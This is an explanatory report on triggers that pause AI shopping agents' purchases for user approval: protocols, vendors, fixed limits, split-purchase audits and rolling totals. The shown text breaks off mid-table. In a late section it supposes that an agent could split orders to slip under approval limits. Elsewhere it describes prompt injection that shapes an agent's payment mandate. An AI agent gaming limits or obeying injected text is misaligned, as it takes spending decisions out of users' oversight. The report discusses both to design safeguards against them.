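# Novelty and anomaly triggers for pausing an AI agent's purchase

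## What is a novelty or anomaly trigger for an agent's purchase?

An AI shopping agent is software that searches for goods, fills a cart and pays on a user's behalf. A trigger is a rule that decides, before payment, whether a purchase needs the user's approval. If the rule fires, the agent pauses and cannot pay until the user approves. A novelty trigger fires on something new, such as an order from a shop the user has never used. An anomaly trigger fires on something out of proportion, such as a grocery bill four times the usual size. Both need a record of past purchases, called a baseline, that shows what is usual.

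Triggers are needed because the buyer is no longer at the checkout. Existing payment systems "assume a human is directly clicking 'buy' on a trusted website", according to the introduction to Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Triggers reserve the user's attention for a few orders, since a user who approves every order by hand gains little from delegating the shopping, and one who approves none will eventually pay for a mistake. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a client alert from the American law firm Goodwin, recommends a "pause-and-confirm" step for unusual merchants, atypical amounts and new payment rails. It does not specify how unusual a merchant or an amount has to be, which is most of the difficulty.

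### From the request to the issuer's approval

Suppose a person tells an agent to find a replacement water filter for under $50 that arrives by Friday. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) divides an agent payment into intent, authorization, payment and fulfillment, and this request is the intent. The agent reads product pages and reviews, chooses a filter, and opens a checkout session, which is a temporary order record on the merchant's server. The merchant returns the items, prices and a total, which changes as the agent adds an address and a delivery option. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a checkout standard from OpenAI and Stripe, the merchant keeps the authoritative version of this record, so the agent's copy can become outdated. The payment company Adyen gives agents an optional step for fetching the session again to update the total.

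The agent next needs permission to pay. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant signs the checkout it is offering, and the agent assembles two mandates, which are signed records of what the user authorised. The checkout mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent is buying. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the wallet (which AP2 calls the "credential provider") and the payment companies.

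AP2 has two modes, and triggers matter only in the one where the human is absent. With the human present, the user reviews and approves the final checkout, so every purchase already waits for a person. With the human absent, the user signs constraints beforehand, such as a maximum price or a list of permitted sellers, and the agent later signs the final checkout with its own key. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is another checkout standard. Its *Checkout Capability* requires the user to complete the order by hand in a trusted interface unless the AP2 extension is in place.

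Once the mandates pass, the wallet releases a payment credential limited to this checkout. The merchant hands it to a payment processor, and an authorisation request travels over the card network to the bank that issued the card (the issuer), which approves or declines it. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, leaves this last step out of scope because AP2 neither defines nor changes it.

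### Who can run a trigger, and what each can see

The agent platform, meaning the company that runs the agent, can act earliest and with the most context. It has the request, the pages the agent read, the cart, and the history of purchases made through the agent. It has no record of what the person buys elsewhere, so a seller that is new to the platform may be the person's regular pharmacy. The platform must also allow for a faulty agent. AP2 treats the agent itself as a potential attacker and requires every verification step to run in deterministic code, ordinary software that returns the same answer for the same input. A trigger on the platform needs the same separation from the language model. If the model judges whether its own purchase looks odd, an instruction hidden in a web page can corrupt both the purchase and the judgement.

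The merchant sees every item and fee, and its own past dealings with the buyer. It may also learn which consumer the agent is buying for. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* describes a signed token that identifies the consumer, with optional device, location or loyalty identifiers. Under UCP, the merchant can mark a finished checkout as needing the buyer's review, and the platform must then send the user to the merchant's own page. The specification's examples are a first-purchase policy and a high-value order, with $500 as the sample threshold. Because the merchant cannot see what the person buys elsewhere, a first-purchase policy only detects that the buyer is new to that merchant. A dishonest merchant will not flag its own order.

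What a wallet can detect depends on its design. AP2's *Payment Mandate* contains the payee, the amount, the payment instrument and a hash of the checkout (a short fingerprint that changes if the checkout changes), but not the items themselves. A wallet with only this record can detect a new payee or a large sum, but it cannot distinguish a water filter from a gift card sold by the same shop. The wallet in *Agentic checkout*, a small software project, fetches the session directly from the merchant, discards the agent's version of the cart, and checks item categories, a cap per item, the merchant's web domain and the total.

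Of the parties to a purchase, the issuer sees the most of the card's spending history but the least about the purchase itself. Stripe's *The Authorization object*, which documents the record that card-issuing businesses receive, lists the amount, the merchant's name, city and category, and the results of address and security-code checks, but has no field for a list of items. The issuer also doesn't normally know what the user asked for. 11:FS's *Trust is the new infrastructure in agentic commerce* gives the example of a customer who wants a Paris hotel for under £600. A £580 hotel charge fits that instruction and a £580 charge from an electronics retailer does not, but an issuer without the instruction can judge the charges only by its general knowledge of the customer.

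Card companies are trying to fill that gap. EMVCo, the body that writes technical specifications for card payments, has published a draft framework for "Intent Services", a shared record of what the consumer authorised that payment companies could consult before, during and after a purchase. EMVCo released the draft on September 1, 2026, and adoption is voluntary, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*. The article's example is an agent with $300 a month for groceries. Each order looks fine alone, but the fourth exceeds the budget, which no one can detect without a record of the other three.

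### Four triggers and a fixed limit

A first-time merchant trigger fires when the seller does not appear in the baseline. For example, an agent that has always bought a water filter from one hardware chain finds it $6 cheaper on a site the person has never used, and stops to ask.

An unusual-category trigger fires when the kind of purchase is missing from the baseline or rare in it, such as when an agent that has bought only groceries and cleaning supplies tries to pay a jeweller. When the items aren't visible, the best available clue is the merchant category code, a four-digit code that card networks use to classify sellers by line of business (5734 covers computer software stores). The code describes the seller, so a gift card bought at a supermarket still looks like a grocery purchase.

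An unusual-amount trigger fires when a price is far from the person's past spending, either overall or with that seller. For example, it could fire when a weekly grocery order that normally costs about $90 comes to $340 because the agent chose cases of twelve when the person wanted single bottles.

A cart-change trigger fires when the items, price, fees, seller or payee differ between what the user or agent chose and what the agent is about to pay for. For example, it fires when a $60 concert ticket reaches the payment step at $78 after a service fee. Because it compares the purchase with the choice rather than the baseline, it works from the first day, when a new user has no history. AP2's fingerprint detects only some of these changes. A checkout swapped after signing no longer matches the fingerprint, but a fee added between the choice and the signature passes because the agent signs the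 version that includes the fee.

A fixed limit is a dollar amount above which every purchase pauses. With a limit of $100, a monthly $130 pet-food order that has not changed in two years pauses every time, while a $95 order from a shop that opened yesterday goes through. Fixed rules are easy to write and enforce, and Visa (2026) lists spending limits among its controls for agent payments. AP2's payment mandate has constraints for an amount range, a list of allowed payees and a total budget, but none for whether a purchase is unlike the person's past purchases. Developers may add new constraint types if they specify how to evaluate them.

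Which triggers a party can run follows from what it can see.

| Who runs the trigger | First-time merchant | Unusual category | Unusual amount | Cart change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent platform | Yes, against purchases made through the agent | Yes, from the items | Yes | Yes |
| Merchant | Only as "new customer here" | Only within its own range of goods | Against this buyer's earlier orders with it | Within its own checkout session |
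| Wallet | Yes, against payments from this wallet | From the payee's business, or from the items if it fetches the cart | Yes | Only if it fetches the cart |
| Issuer | Yes, against the card's history | By merchant category code | Yes | No |

### Allow, pause, delay or refuse

A trigger only detects a novel or anomalous purchase. The system must then allow the purchase, pause it until the user approves, delay it, or refuse it. Delaying a purchase means placing the order but holding its completion for a set time, called the delay window, in which the user can cancel. The main difference between pausing and delaying is that a delayed purchase goes through if the user does not react, while a paused one does not.

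Few parties can give all four responses. According to Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations*, a business that issues cards has two seconds to approve or decline a payment before a preset default applies, which is too little time for a person to answer a question. Stripe's workaround, still in preview, is a "fraud challenge" in which the business declines the payment. The cardholder then gets a text message and can retry. An agent at the checkout receives a refusal, and the purchase goes through only if the agent tries again.

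The agent platform, the wallet and the merchant can wait longer, though not indefinitely. A UCP checkout session expires after six hours unless the merchant sets another time, so a user who sees the request the next morning may find the cart gone. Some of the mechanisms for a delay already exist. AP2's payment mandate has an optional field for a later execution date, and on Stripe's issuing service an approved amount stays on hold until the merchant collects it, cancels it or lets it lapse. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* comes close to the other three responses, since each request for a payment token carries a risk signal with a recommended action of "authorized", "manual_review" or "blocked". It does not specify who does the manual review, and the reviewer need not be the user.

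### What can be wrong with a purchase

An unwanted purchase is one that the user would have turned down if they had seen it and known the facts. It can happen in three ways, and a trigger catches some better than others.

Someone else may have made the purchase with a stolen card or a hijacked account. This is the classic case of card fraud, and the thief has no reason to follow the owner's buying habits.

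A purchase that looks normal may still be the agent's mistake. Goodwin's lawyers describe a connecting flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. If the person often flies with that airline at about that price, the merchant, category and amount are all normal, and the cart never changed. Signatures would not catch the mistake either. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that a signed mandate is strong evidence of the facts it contains but does not show that the signed cart matched the person's request.

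Somebody may also have deceived the agent, through a fake shop or through prompt injection, which is text planted in a page or message that an agent reads and follows as an instruction. The deception happens before anyone signs. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) cites a red-team analysis, a test by deliberate attack, in which AP2's cryptography could work correctly while an injected instruction shaped the mandate. The real agent then presents a genuine credential for a purchase the user never wanted. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes more generally that authorisation must continuously assess behaviour as well as check identity and credentials. Triggers are a simple form of that assessment.

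The cause also affects who bears the loss. Goodwin reads US law as presuming that a transfer from a consumer's bank account is authorised once the consumer has given an agent the credentials, even if the agent exceeds what the consumer intended. Credit card holders have more protection because they can dispute charges for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. A pause before payment is therefore more useful when the money comes straight from a bank account.

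### Measuring a trigger

Suppose an agent makes 104 purchases, 100 that the user wanted and 4 that the user did not. A trigger pauses 10 of the wanted purchases and 3 of the unwanted ones. The false-alarm rate is the share of wanted purchases that the trigger pauses, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Recall is the share of unwanted purchases that it pauses, 3 of 4, or 75%. Precision is the share of paused purchases that were unwanted, 3 of 13, or about 23%.

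Recall includes every bad purchase that the trigger pauses, even if the user then approves it. Someone who taps "approve" out of habit can let all three bad purchases through, so recall is the upper limit on the share of bad purchases that pausing can prevent. Precision is closest to the user's experience because it is the chance that an interruption was worth having. It falls as unwanted purchases become rarer, even if the trigger stays the same.

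The worked examples use one invented person, the example shopper, and invented figures. The shopper's agent makes 20 purchases a month and made 240 in the last year. In that record, 24 merchants appear exactly once. The median purchase costs $30, and a few cost many times that. One purchase in 1,000 is unwanted, or about one every four years. Every pause in between is a false alarm.

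## Which agent payment systems pause a purchase today, and on what grounds?

In late 2026, an agent's purchase usually pauses because the user must approve every purchase or because the purchase exceeds a dollar limit. Some systems also use a list of permitted sellers. Of the systems and standards described below, only the Legal Context Protocol, a standard for recording the legal terms of agents' deals, recommends, but does not require, a pause when a seller is new or a purchase looks anomalous.

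### Approval of every purchase

In June 2026 Visa connected its payment network to ChatGPT, so users can link a Visa card and let the chatbot buy from potentially any merchant that accepts Visa. The announced controls are spending limits, required approval steps and approved merchants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping*. The article does not specify the size of the limits, who approves the merchants or which purchases need approval.

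Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, expects that at first agents will notify the person before most payments and wait for confirmation. After a thousand approvals, he said, the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" A thousand good purchases are weaker evidence than they seem, because at the example shopper's rate of unwanted purchases, there is a 37% chance that a thousand in a row include none. A user who then turns off every prompt also loses the ones for unfamiliar shops, which a novelty trigger would keep.

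Stripe's digital wallet, Link, has no such middle setting yet. When Stripe opened it to agents on April 29, 2026, product manager Dan Hill wrote in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that a person had to review each request, and that Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent could act alone. According to Link's help page in late November, people still had to approve every purchase with a passkey, face or fingerprint, and could not use a password instead.

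The agent sends Link a "spend request" with the amount, the seller and an explanation of at least 100 characters. If the user approves, Link gives the agent a one-time card number or a payment token. The user has 30 minutes to respond, according to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*. Link's help page gives 30 minutes in one answer and 10 in another. The 10-minute figure may come from the agent's software, which by default stops waiting after 10 minutes even though the request is still open.

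The biometric check proves that a person agreed, but Link describes that agreement as "only an approval of the proposed spend amount", and the user remains responsible if the agent buys a different product from the one it showed. The agent writes the explanation that the user reads, so if a fake shop deceives the agent, the agent will pass the false information on to the user. When the agent pays with a one-time card number, it also supplies the seller's name. Link itself identifies the seller only when the agent pays by token.

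Link requires an agent to ask for approval again if shipping or tax pushes the total above the approved amount. A different item at the same price would not trigger a new request.

Stripe's guide also lists spending limits per transaction, per day and per 30 days. According to the help page, the limit may vary with the agent and the user's purchase behaviour, which is the closest Link comes to using a baseline. But such a limit caps spending without identifying unusual purchases, and Link doesn't publish the amounts or how it sets them. The card's issuer can also pause a purchase by requiring a 3D Secure challenge, and the request resumes once the cardholder has confirmed their identity to the bank. An issuer may well do this because a payment looks unusual, but the guide does not give the bank's reasons.

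Claude Duet, a background agent that Anthropic released in preview on October 21, 2026, also makes online purchases with the user's approval, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*.

### Walmart's spending limits and its right to ask

Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced Agent Profiles, a gateway for outside agents, and new terms for them. Agents had been signing in as the customer, which mixed their purchases with the customer's in one account history. Each agent now gets its own profile within the account. The customer either approves every purchase or sets a spending limit, such as Walmart's examples of $50, $100 and $200. Walmart compared this to adding an authorised user to a credit card. The Straits Times does not specify whether the limit applies to each order or to a running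 total. Under a $100 limit per order, an agent could place five $90 orders without asking.

Walmart's gateway is for assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Muse, according to CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Muse began buying through it in late November, in an invitation-only beta. According to etailment's *Walmart* (2026), a German trade report, Walmart requires human approval before every agent purchase outside the gateway. Inside it, the agent can complete the payment alone if it stays within the customer's limits, but Walmart may still demand an extra approval.

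Walmart could use that reserved right to apply a novelty trigger, and it is well placed to do so because it has a baseline for each shopper. Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta's Muse shop its shelves* explains that Walmart can already identify a customer's usual brand of milk for Muse without handing over the purchase history. But none of these accounts gives the grounds on which Walmart would use the right.

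Walmart earns money when an order goes through, and Search Engine Journal's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* reports that a Walmart executive said advertisers pay the company for conversion, meaning completed sales. But when a customer successfully disputes a credit card purchase, the merchant usually bears the loss, as Goodwin's lawyers point out. A retailer therefore has some reason to interrupt an order the customer is likely to dispute, but less reason to interrupt one the customer will merely regret.

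### What Visa and Mastercard require

The card networks also have rules for agents. According to an alert by the law firm Goodwin, republished on Mondaq, Visa requires a company whose agents place orders to register with it, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. The company must therefore stop a purchase that falls outside the user's instruction. As Goodwin summarises them, the rules do not require it to stop a purchase that follows the instruction but looks nothing like the user's past purchases. Goodwin itself recommends a "pause-and-confirm" step for unusual merchants and amounts.

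Goodwin says the networks aim partly to "slow down" adoption. It warns that following the rules will probably protect a company from network fines but not from a customer who claims that the agent exceeded its authority. The firm concludes that asking users to review the merchant's terms before every purchase would reduce the risk but make the product less attractive.

According to TechRound, Visa also has a protocol that helps merchants tell genuine agents from malicious bots. It identifies the buyer's software but does not assess the purchase, so a genuine agent buying from a fake shop would pass the check.

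Mastercard's main contribution is Verifiable Intent, a signed record developed with Google. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards, describes it as the evidence layer. It links the user to a cryptographic key, records the limits the user set, and shows the merchant and the issuer only the part each needs. An issuer that receives it can check whether a payment fits the user's instruction. This partly fills the gap in what issuers know, but the instruction doesn't show what the user normally buys.

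### AP2 refuses a purchase outside the mandate

Google and Mastercard have given AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance for standardisation. AP2's terminology has changed since its launch. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an article by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes an Intent Mandate for the user's instructions and a Cart Mandate for the specific purchase. Version 0.2 uses checkout and payment mandates instead, each of which can be open or closed. An open mandate holds the user's conditions before anyone has chosen a cart, while a closed one covers a single finished checkout.

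When the user won't be present for the purchase, they sign only the open mandates. The merchant later checks the cart against the user's conditions, and the wallet checks the payment. If a condition isn't met, AP2 requires the merchant or wallet to return an error.

The result is a refusal, not a pause. The verification rules end with the error, so the agent's developer has to decide whether the agent asks the user, looks for another seller or gives up. If the agent asks, it will need the user's signature on the finished checkout, which amounts to switching to the human-present mode.

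Two other AP2 provisions limit the damage from a bad agent without relying on the user's history. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. It also bars an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has a rejection receipt for the last one, which stops the agent from approving several checkouts on one permission.

A developer could add a first-time merchant condition to AP2 as a new constraint, which the wallet would check against its record of past payees. This would let the user approve a purchase from a new seller, whereas AP2's existing list of allowed payees rejects every seller not on it, including a hardware site with a cheaper water filter.

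### Corporate cards and the named supplier

Companies have long limited both how much employees can spend and where, and the cards now sold for agents follow the same pattern. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* that the payment processor FIS endorsed virtual cards for agents in October, with preset spending limits, lists of allowed merchants and automatic expiry. According to Hill, Stripe sells tools for building similar cards, with per-card permissions and fraud controls that run when a payment arrives.

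An agent's purchase can be under the spending limit and still fall outside what the company approved. If a company approves a renewal with a named supplier, for example, the approval doesn't cover a cheaper purchase from another supplier, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out. This rule compares the seller with the one the company approved, so it also stops a switch to a supplier the company paid last month, which a first-time merchant trigger would let through.

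In a survey cited by PYMNTS, 57% of finance chiefs reported requiring two approvals or a callback for outgoing payments, but few households would accept those checks for groceries.

### The Legal Context Protocol

In September 2026 PYMNTS reported that the Legal Context Protocol "halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off". But the American Arbitration Association, which runs the standard with the company Integra Ledger, writes in *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* that the protocol "is not a checkpoint in the transaction" and does not slow or block a deal.

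At its core, Legal Context Protocol ties a fingerprint of the seller's terms to the payment, so that either side can later prove what they agreed. Its *Buyer Policy* describes the rules that can halt a purchase, which the buyer writes and runs in its own software before the agent signs anything. The standard does not require any particular policy, but it suggests sending a transaction to a human when the amount exceeds a cap, when the counterparty is new, when the terms involve an unfamiliar jurisdiction or dispute body, or when the agent has marked the transaction as anomalous "on other grounds".

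The rule for new counterparties is a true novelty trigger. The anomaly rule is much weaker because the text does not define "anomalous" and relies on the agent to mark anomalies. The other checks read structured fields, such as the amount and the jurisdiction, so an instruction planted in the wording of the terms cannot alter them, but an agent that has followed such an instruction may see nothing anomalous to mark. The policy also lets a "supervisor agent" with greater authority approve a purchase in place of a person, in which case the user never sees it.

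Legal Context Protocol gives a sample configuration for an annual spending commitment that requires human approval above $10,000 and has no rule for new counterparties. A buyer who copies it gets neither a novelty trigger nor an anomaly trigger.

### Banks and shops that refuse agents

JPMorgan Chase blocks AI agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers hand over the card number, PYMNTS reported on November 13, 2026, citing The Wall Street Journal. Agents can use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup with the customer's permission. Agents' purchases also go through on Stripe's one-time virtual cards, though merchants complain that these count as commercial cards and cost more to accept.

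Banks are stricter about agents' access to bank accounts than about card purchases. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, told investors in October that the bank would not let "just any agent" in from outside. Bank of America has told customers never to share their login with an agent, and that they are responsible for what happens if they do, according to Search Engine Journal's *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways* (2026). Cross reports that Citigroup also restricts agents from moving customers' money. A Citigroup customer's agent may therefore be able to buy a television with the customer's card but not pay for it by bank transfer.

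Amazon has a similar policy as a merchant. It blocked Muse in September, although the two companies were reportedly discussing its return by late November. All these refusals depend on who is buying, so a weekly order of the same groceries is refused just like a $2,000 order from an unknown jeweller, and the user cannot approve either one through the agent.

### How the systems compare

| System | What stops a purchase | Trigger for unfamiliar purchases |
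|---|---|---|
| Visa in ChatGPT (June 2026) | Approval of most purchases at first, spending limits, approved merchants | None announced |
| Link (November 2026) | Approval of every purchase, plus spending caps | None of its own; the card's issuer may demand a check |
| Walmart, inside its gateway (November 2026) | The customer's limit, or approval of every purchase | Possible, since Walmart may ask for extra approval on grounds it has not published |
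| Walmart, outside its gateway | Approval of every purchase | None needed |
| AP2 with the human absent (version 0.2) | Refusal if the purchase breaks a signed condition | None defined |
| FIS's proposed cards for agents (October 2026) | Spending limits, allowed merchants, expiry | None reported |
| Legal Context Protocol's buyer policy | Whatever the buyer's policy contains; a monetary cap among the suggestions | Suggested for new counterparties and for "anomalous" transactions, without a definition |
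| JPMorgan credit cards (November 2026) | Refusal when the customer has given the agent the card number | None; the block applies to the agent |

The published accounts of these systems contain no false-alarm rates. A system that pauses every purchase necessarily has 100% recall and a 100% false-alarm rate. For the example shopper, its precision is 0.1%.

There may be little to measure in the other systems so far. Search Engine Journal reported that the food-delivery company DoorDash had 993 million orders of all kinds in one quarter, but its chief executive, Tony Xu, said in the autumn that it had received "maybe several hundred orders in total" from outside agents. A company with several hundred agent orders could count how many wanted purchases a trigger would have paused. It could not estimate recall, the share of unwanted purchases the trigger would catch, because at the example shopper's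 rate those orders would probably include no unwanted purchases.

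## What do fixed dollar limits achieve, and how do split purchases defeat them?

Most agent payment systems in late 2026 rely on dollar limits, which companies and governments have long applied to their own employees. Auditors have studied how well those limits work and how employees evade them by splitting one purchase into several.

### The approval matrix

An approval matrix is a table that shows who must sign for a purchase of a given size. An invented company might use this one:

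| Amount of the purchase | Who must approve it |
|---|---|
| Up to $500 | The employee placing the order |
| $500.01 to $5,000 | The employee's manager |
| $5,000.01 to $50,000 | The head of the department |
| Above $50,000 | The chief financial officer |

Suppose a team needs six laptops at $1,250 each. The order comes to $7,500, so the head of the department must sign. If the employee orders three laptops on Monday and three on Tuesday, each order comes to $3,750 and the manager's signature is enough. The company still spends $7,500, but without the department head's approval. This is called a split purchase, in which one purchase is divided into smaller ones so that each stays under an approval limit.

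A fixed limit for a shopping agent is a matrix with two rows, one for the agent and one for the user. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) similarly compare an agent that asks for human approval to an employee who refers a decision to a manager. They want the agent itself to reason about its rules before it acts, but acknowledge that a language model can reach different decisions on the same case and that prompt injection can lead it to break a rule. A dollar limit avoids both problems because ordinary software outside the model can compare the price with the limit.

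### What a fixed limit guarantees

With a $100 limit, no single purchase above $100 goes through without the user's approval, whether it results from the agent's mistake, a fake shop or prompt injection. This holds as long as the agent can't change the limit or pay by another route.

A fixed dollar limit on each purchase does not cap total spending, because the agent can place any number of orders below it. *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008), a US Government Accountability Office audit, describes a tire subcontractor that charged a US Forest Service card 91 times between July 2005 and March 2006, for $115,000 in all. The average charge was about $1,260, roughly half the $2,500 above which federal purchases then needed extra checks. Neither the cardholder nor the official who reviewed the card noticed the improper charges until March 2006. The bank allowed disputes only within 60 days,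 so the cardholder recovered $39,000.

A cumulative cap limits what the agent can spend without approval over a period, such as $300 in any 30 days. The user can then lose at most the cap multiplied by the number of periods before they notice, or $900 if they notice after 90 days. European payment law similarly limits the running total or number of small online payments that can skip a strong identity check.

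The loss also depends on how the system counts the period. Suppose a household spends about $1,000 a month through its agent and sets a cap of $1,200. If the cap resets each calendar month, a thief can take the whole $1,200 on the first of the month. A rolling cap counts the last 30 days, so the household's own purchases have already used about $1,000 of it and the thief can take only about $200 at once. The household's ordinary orders then start to pause, which alerts the user that something is wrong.

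Fixed limits need no purchase history, so they work from the first order. They are also predictable. A user with a $100 limit knows in advance that a $130 order will pause and why.

A limit also directs attention to the largest purchases. According to GAO, purchases above the $2,500 threshold made up 3% of federal card transactions but 44% of the spending in the year to June 2006. GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017) reports that about 5% of transactions in fiscal year 2014 were above the threshold, accounting for just under half of the money. A household's spending may be less concentrated, but the purchases the user reviews would still make up a larger share of the money than of the orders.

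A fixed dollar limit has to rise with prices, or more of a household's ordinary orders will pause. The US government, for example, reviews its purchasing thresholds for inflation every five years.

### What the amount leaves out

A fixed limit applies regardless of the seller or the goods, so a $100 limit lets through a $40 payment to a fake shop but pauses a family's routine $600 grocery order. Lowering the limit to $30 would pause the fake-shop payment, but also about half of the example shopper's purchases, because their median price is $30.

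GAO found a government case of the same problem, in which a postmaster used his official card for 15 months to subscribe to two internet dating services, for just over $1,100 in total. That is about $75 a month, and a limit low enough to block those charges would have blocked many legitimate office purchases. The type of seller was a much better clue than the amount. But the official who reviewed the card missed the charges even though they were the only ones on it, so a pause would have helped only if that official had paid attention.

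Checking for new payees can also miss repeated theft. A Forest Service employee embezzled $642,000 over six years by writing about 180 checks to a live-in partner. A first-time merchant trigger would have fired on the first check, but if a reviewer had approved it, the partner would have become part of the baseline and the other checks would have passed. The agency learned of the theft from a whistleblower.

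Some companies already combine the payment amount with other signs of risk. In a study cited by PYMNTS in November 2026, 61% of firms reserved real-time identity checks for payments that were high-value or high-risk. A shopping agent's limit could vary with risk too, for example $600 at the family's regular grocer and $20 at an unknown shop.

### Split purchases on US government cards

US federal employees use purchase cards to buy supplies and services for their agencies. They don't need competing quotes for purchases below the micro-purchase threshold if the price is reasonable. The government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT* lists the threshold as $15,000 for most purchases since October 1, 2025, with higher figures for some special cases. A Federal Register (2025) notice announced the increase from $10,000. The threshold was between $2,500 and $3,500 in the years covered by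 the GAO and Department of Agriculture audits.

Federal rules bar agencies from splitting a need that exceeds the threshold into several smaller purchases "merely to" avoid the requirements that apply above it. The USDA Office of Inspector General quotes this wording in its 2018 audit, *CIGIE Purchase Card Initiative*. Whether two small orders are legal can therefore depend on why the buyer placed them separately.

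In one case from GAO's 2008 report, an Agriculture Department employee bought a Toyota Land Cruiser for an overseas office with three checks drawn on a purchase card account, two for $25,000 and one for $7,811. The employee explained the split by saying that the checks had a $25,000 limit printed on them. The department paid more than $1,000 in fees on the checks. Anyone who knows a fixed limit can size payments to fit within it. Two payments at exactly the limit are also a warning sign, and auditors can look for amounts that cluster at or just below a threshold.

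Estimates of how common splitting is depend on which purchases auditors examine. For its 2017 report, GAO drew a random sample of 300 small purchases from more than 17 million, with 100 each from the Defense Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and all other agencies. It found five improper purchases, one of which was a split, and estimated that about 2% of all small purchases were improper. One split in 300 suggests that splitting is rare, but the sample is small, and the true rate could be from almost zero to nearly 2%. If it were one in 300, federal employees would still have made more than 50,000 split purchases in the year sampled.

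The Agriculture Department's auditors looked where splits were more likely. They used software to search the department's more than 420,000 card transactions from the first half of fiscal year 2017 for suspicious ones, such as purchases on holidays, purchases from questionable sellers and apparent splits. They classed the top quarter of the flagged transactions, 20,133 in all, as high-risk and examined a random 100 of them. Eight were potential splits, and in four of these the buyer had avoided the rules that apply above the threshold. That rate implies about 800 violations among the high-risk transactions, although with so small a sample the number could be anywhere from 200 to 2,000.

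Other audits also found few split purchases. The State Department's Office of Inspector General reviewed 580 transactions from fiscal years 2016 and 2017 and found three purchases that employees had split into six transactions to avoid the threshold. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Review of the Internal Revenue Service’s Purchase Card Violations Report* lists 13 instances totalling almost $62,000, an average of roughly $4,800.

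GAO's 2008 report also contains two much higher percentages, but they do not measure splitting. From a random sample of 96 purchases in each group, GAO estimated that the agency could not show that the purchase was properly authorised or that someone other than the buyer had received the goods in 41% of purchases over $50 and 48% of those over $2,500. GAO searched for splits separately and did not estimate how common they were.

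### How auditors find splits, and what they flag by mistake

Auditors can't identify a split purchase from a single transaction, so they search for groups of transactions that have the same buyer and seller, occur close together and add up to more than the limit. In 2008, GAO searched for purchases by the same cardholder from the same seller on the same day. A buyer could evade that search by waiting until the next day, using a colleague's card or ordering from two sellers.

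The search also flags legitimate purchases. For its 2017 report, GAO examined seven suspected splits and found that none was improper. In one case, an employee had paid the same company twice on the same day for maintenance on military housing. The work was on different units, so GAO treated the payments as separate purchases.

The Agriculture Department's inspector general reached the opposite conclusion on similar facts. An employee had bought six copier maintenance agreements from one seller on the same day for different offices in a state. The total was $6,960, above the $3,500 threshold, and the auditors counted the purchase as a violation. Whether six offices have one need or six depends on how a need is defined, and the inspector general blamed the department for not giving its agencies a uniform definition.

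Sellers' names cause further errors. GAO notes that when a buyer pays through a service such as PayPal, the transaction record sometimes shortens the seller's name and adds the payment company's. This can make two unrelated shops look like one seller, or one shop look like two. An agent platform can avoid some of this confusion by recording the shop's web address or business identity, but an issuer that relies on the name in the payment record can't.

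A broad search for suspicious purchases can flag far more than anyone can examine. FEDweek's *IG council calls for tighter controls over purchase cards* reports that in a joint review by 20 inspectors general, software flagged more than 560,000 of 1.8 million transactions, almost a third, as potentially improper. The review's final sample was 1,255 high-risk transactions, according to CIGIE's *Report on the Government Purchase Card Initiative* (2018). FEDweek reports that 501 of them, about 40%, broke a rule, though the auditors found no evidence of fraud. If a shopping agent paused a third of the example shopper's purchases, the shopper would face about seven prompts a month.

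Government auditors usually have to request documents and sometimes interview employees to decide whether two orders were really one purchase. A shopping agent's system could ask the user, who already knows. But the system must decide before the second payment whether to ask, whereas auditors search records after the money is spent.

### Why an agent may split an order

An agent may split a purchase without trying to avoid the limit. Suppose a user with a $100 limit asks for a lamp and a shelf for a home office. The agent finds both at one shop, for $95 and $85. The shop takes $10 off each order, so the agent places two orders to save the user another $10. The agent would have had to ask the user about a single order for both, but each separate order is under $100, so it doesn't ask.

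Purchases may also be split for ordinary reasons, such as an item being out of stock until later in the week or costing less at a second shop. A system may give each item on a list to a separate agent, and none of the agents would know what the others were spending.

Time pressure can also lead an agent to avoid the limit. A paused order may wait hours for the user, and the price or the cart may expire in the meantime. An agent told to finish quickly could learn, or work out, that small orders go through sooner, and so avoid the limit without being instructed to.

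The federal ban is therefore a poor model for agents. It depends on the buyer's purpose, which auditors infer from documents and interviews, and an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. A rule for agents should apply to the combined total of separate orders, whatever the reason for placing them separately.

### Rolling totals by merchant and by task

A rolling total applies the limit to a group of recent purchases instead of to each one. A merchant total adds up what the agent has spent at one seller over a set time, such as a day or a week. A task total adds up what the agent has spent on one request, across all sellers. The agent pauses before any purchase that would take the total over the limit.

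The table shows how these rules treat five cases, all with a limit of $100.

| Purchases | Each order | Merchant total, one day | Merchant total, seven days | Task total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp ($95) and shelf ($85) from one shop, same day, one request | Both pass | Shelf pauses | Shelf pauses | Shelf pauses |
| The same items, three days apart | Both pass | Both pass | Shelf pauses | Shelf pauses |
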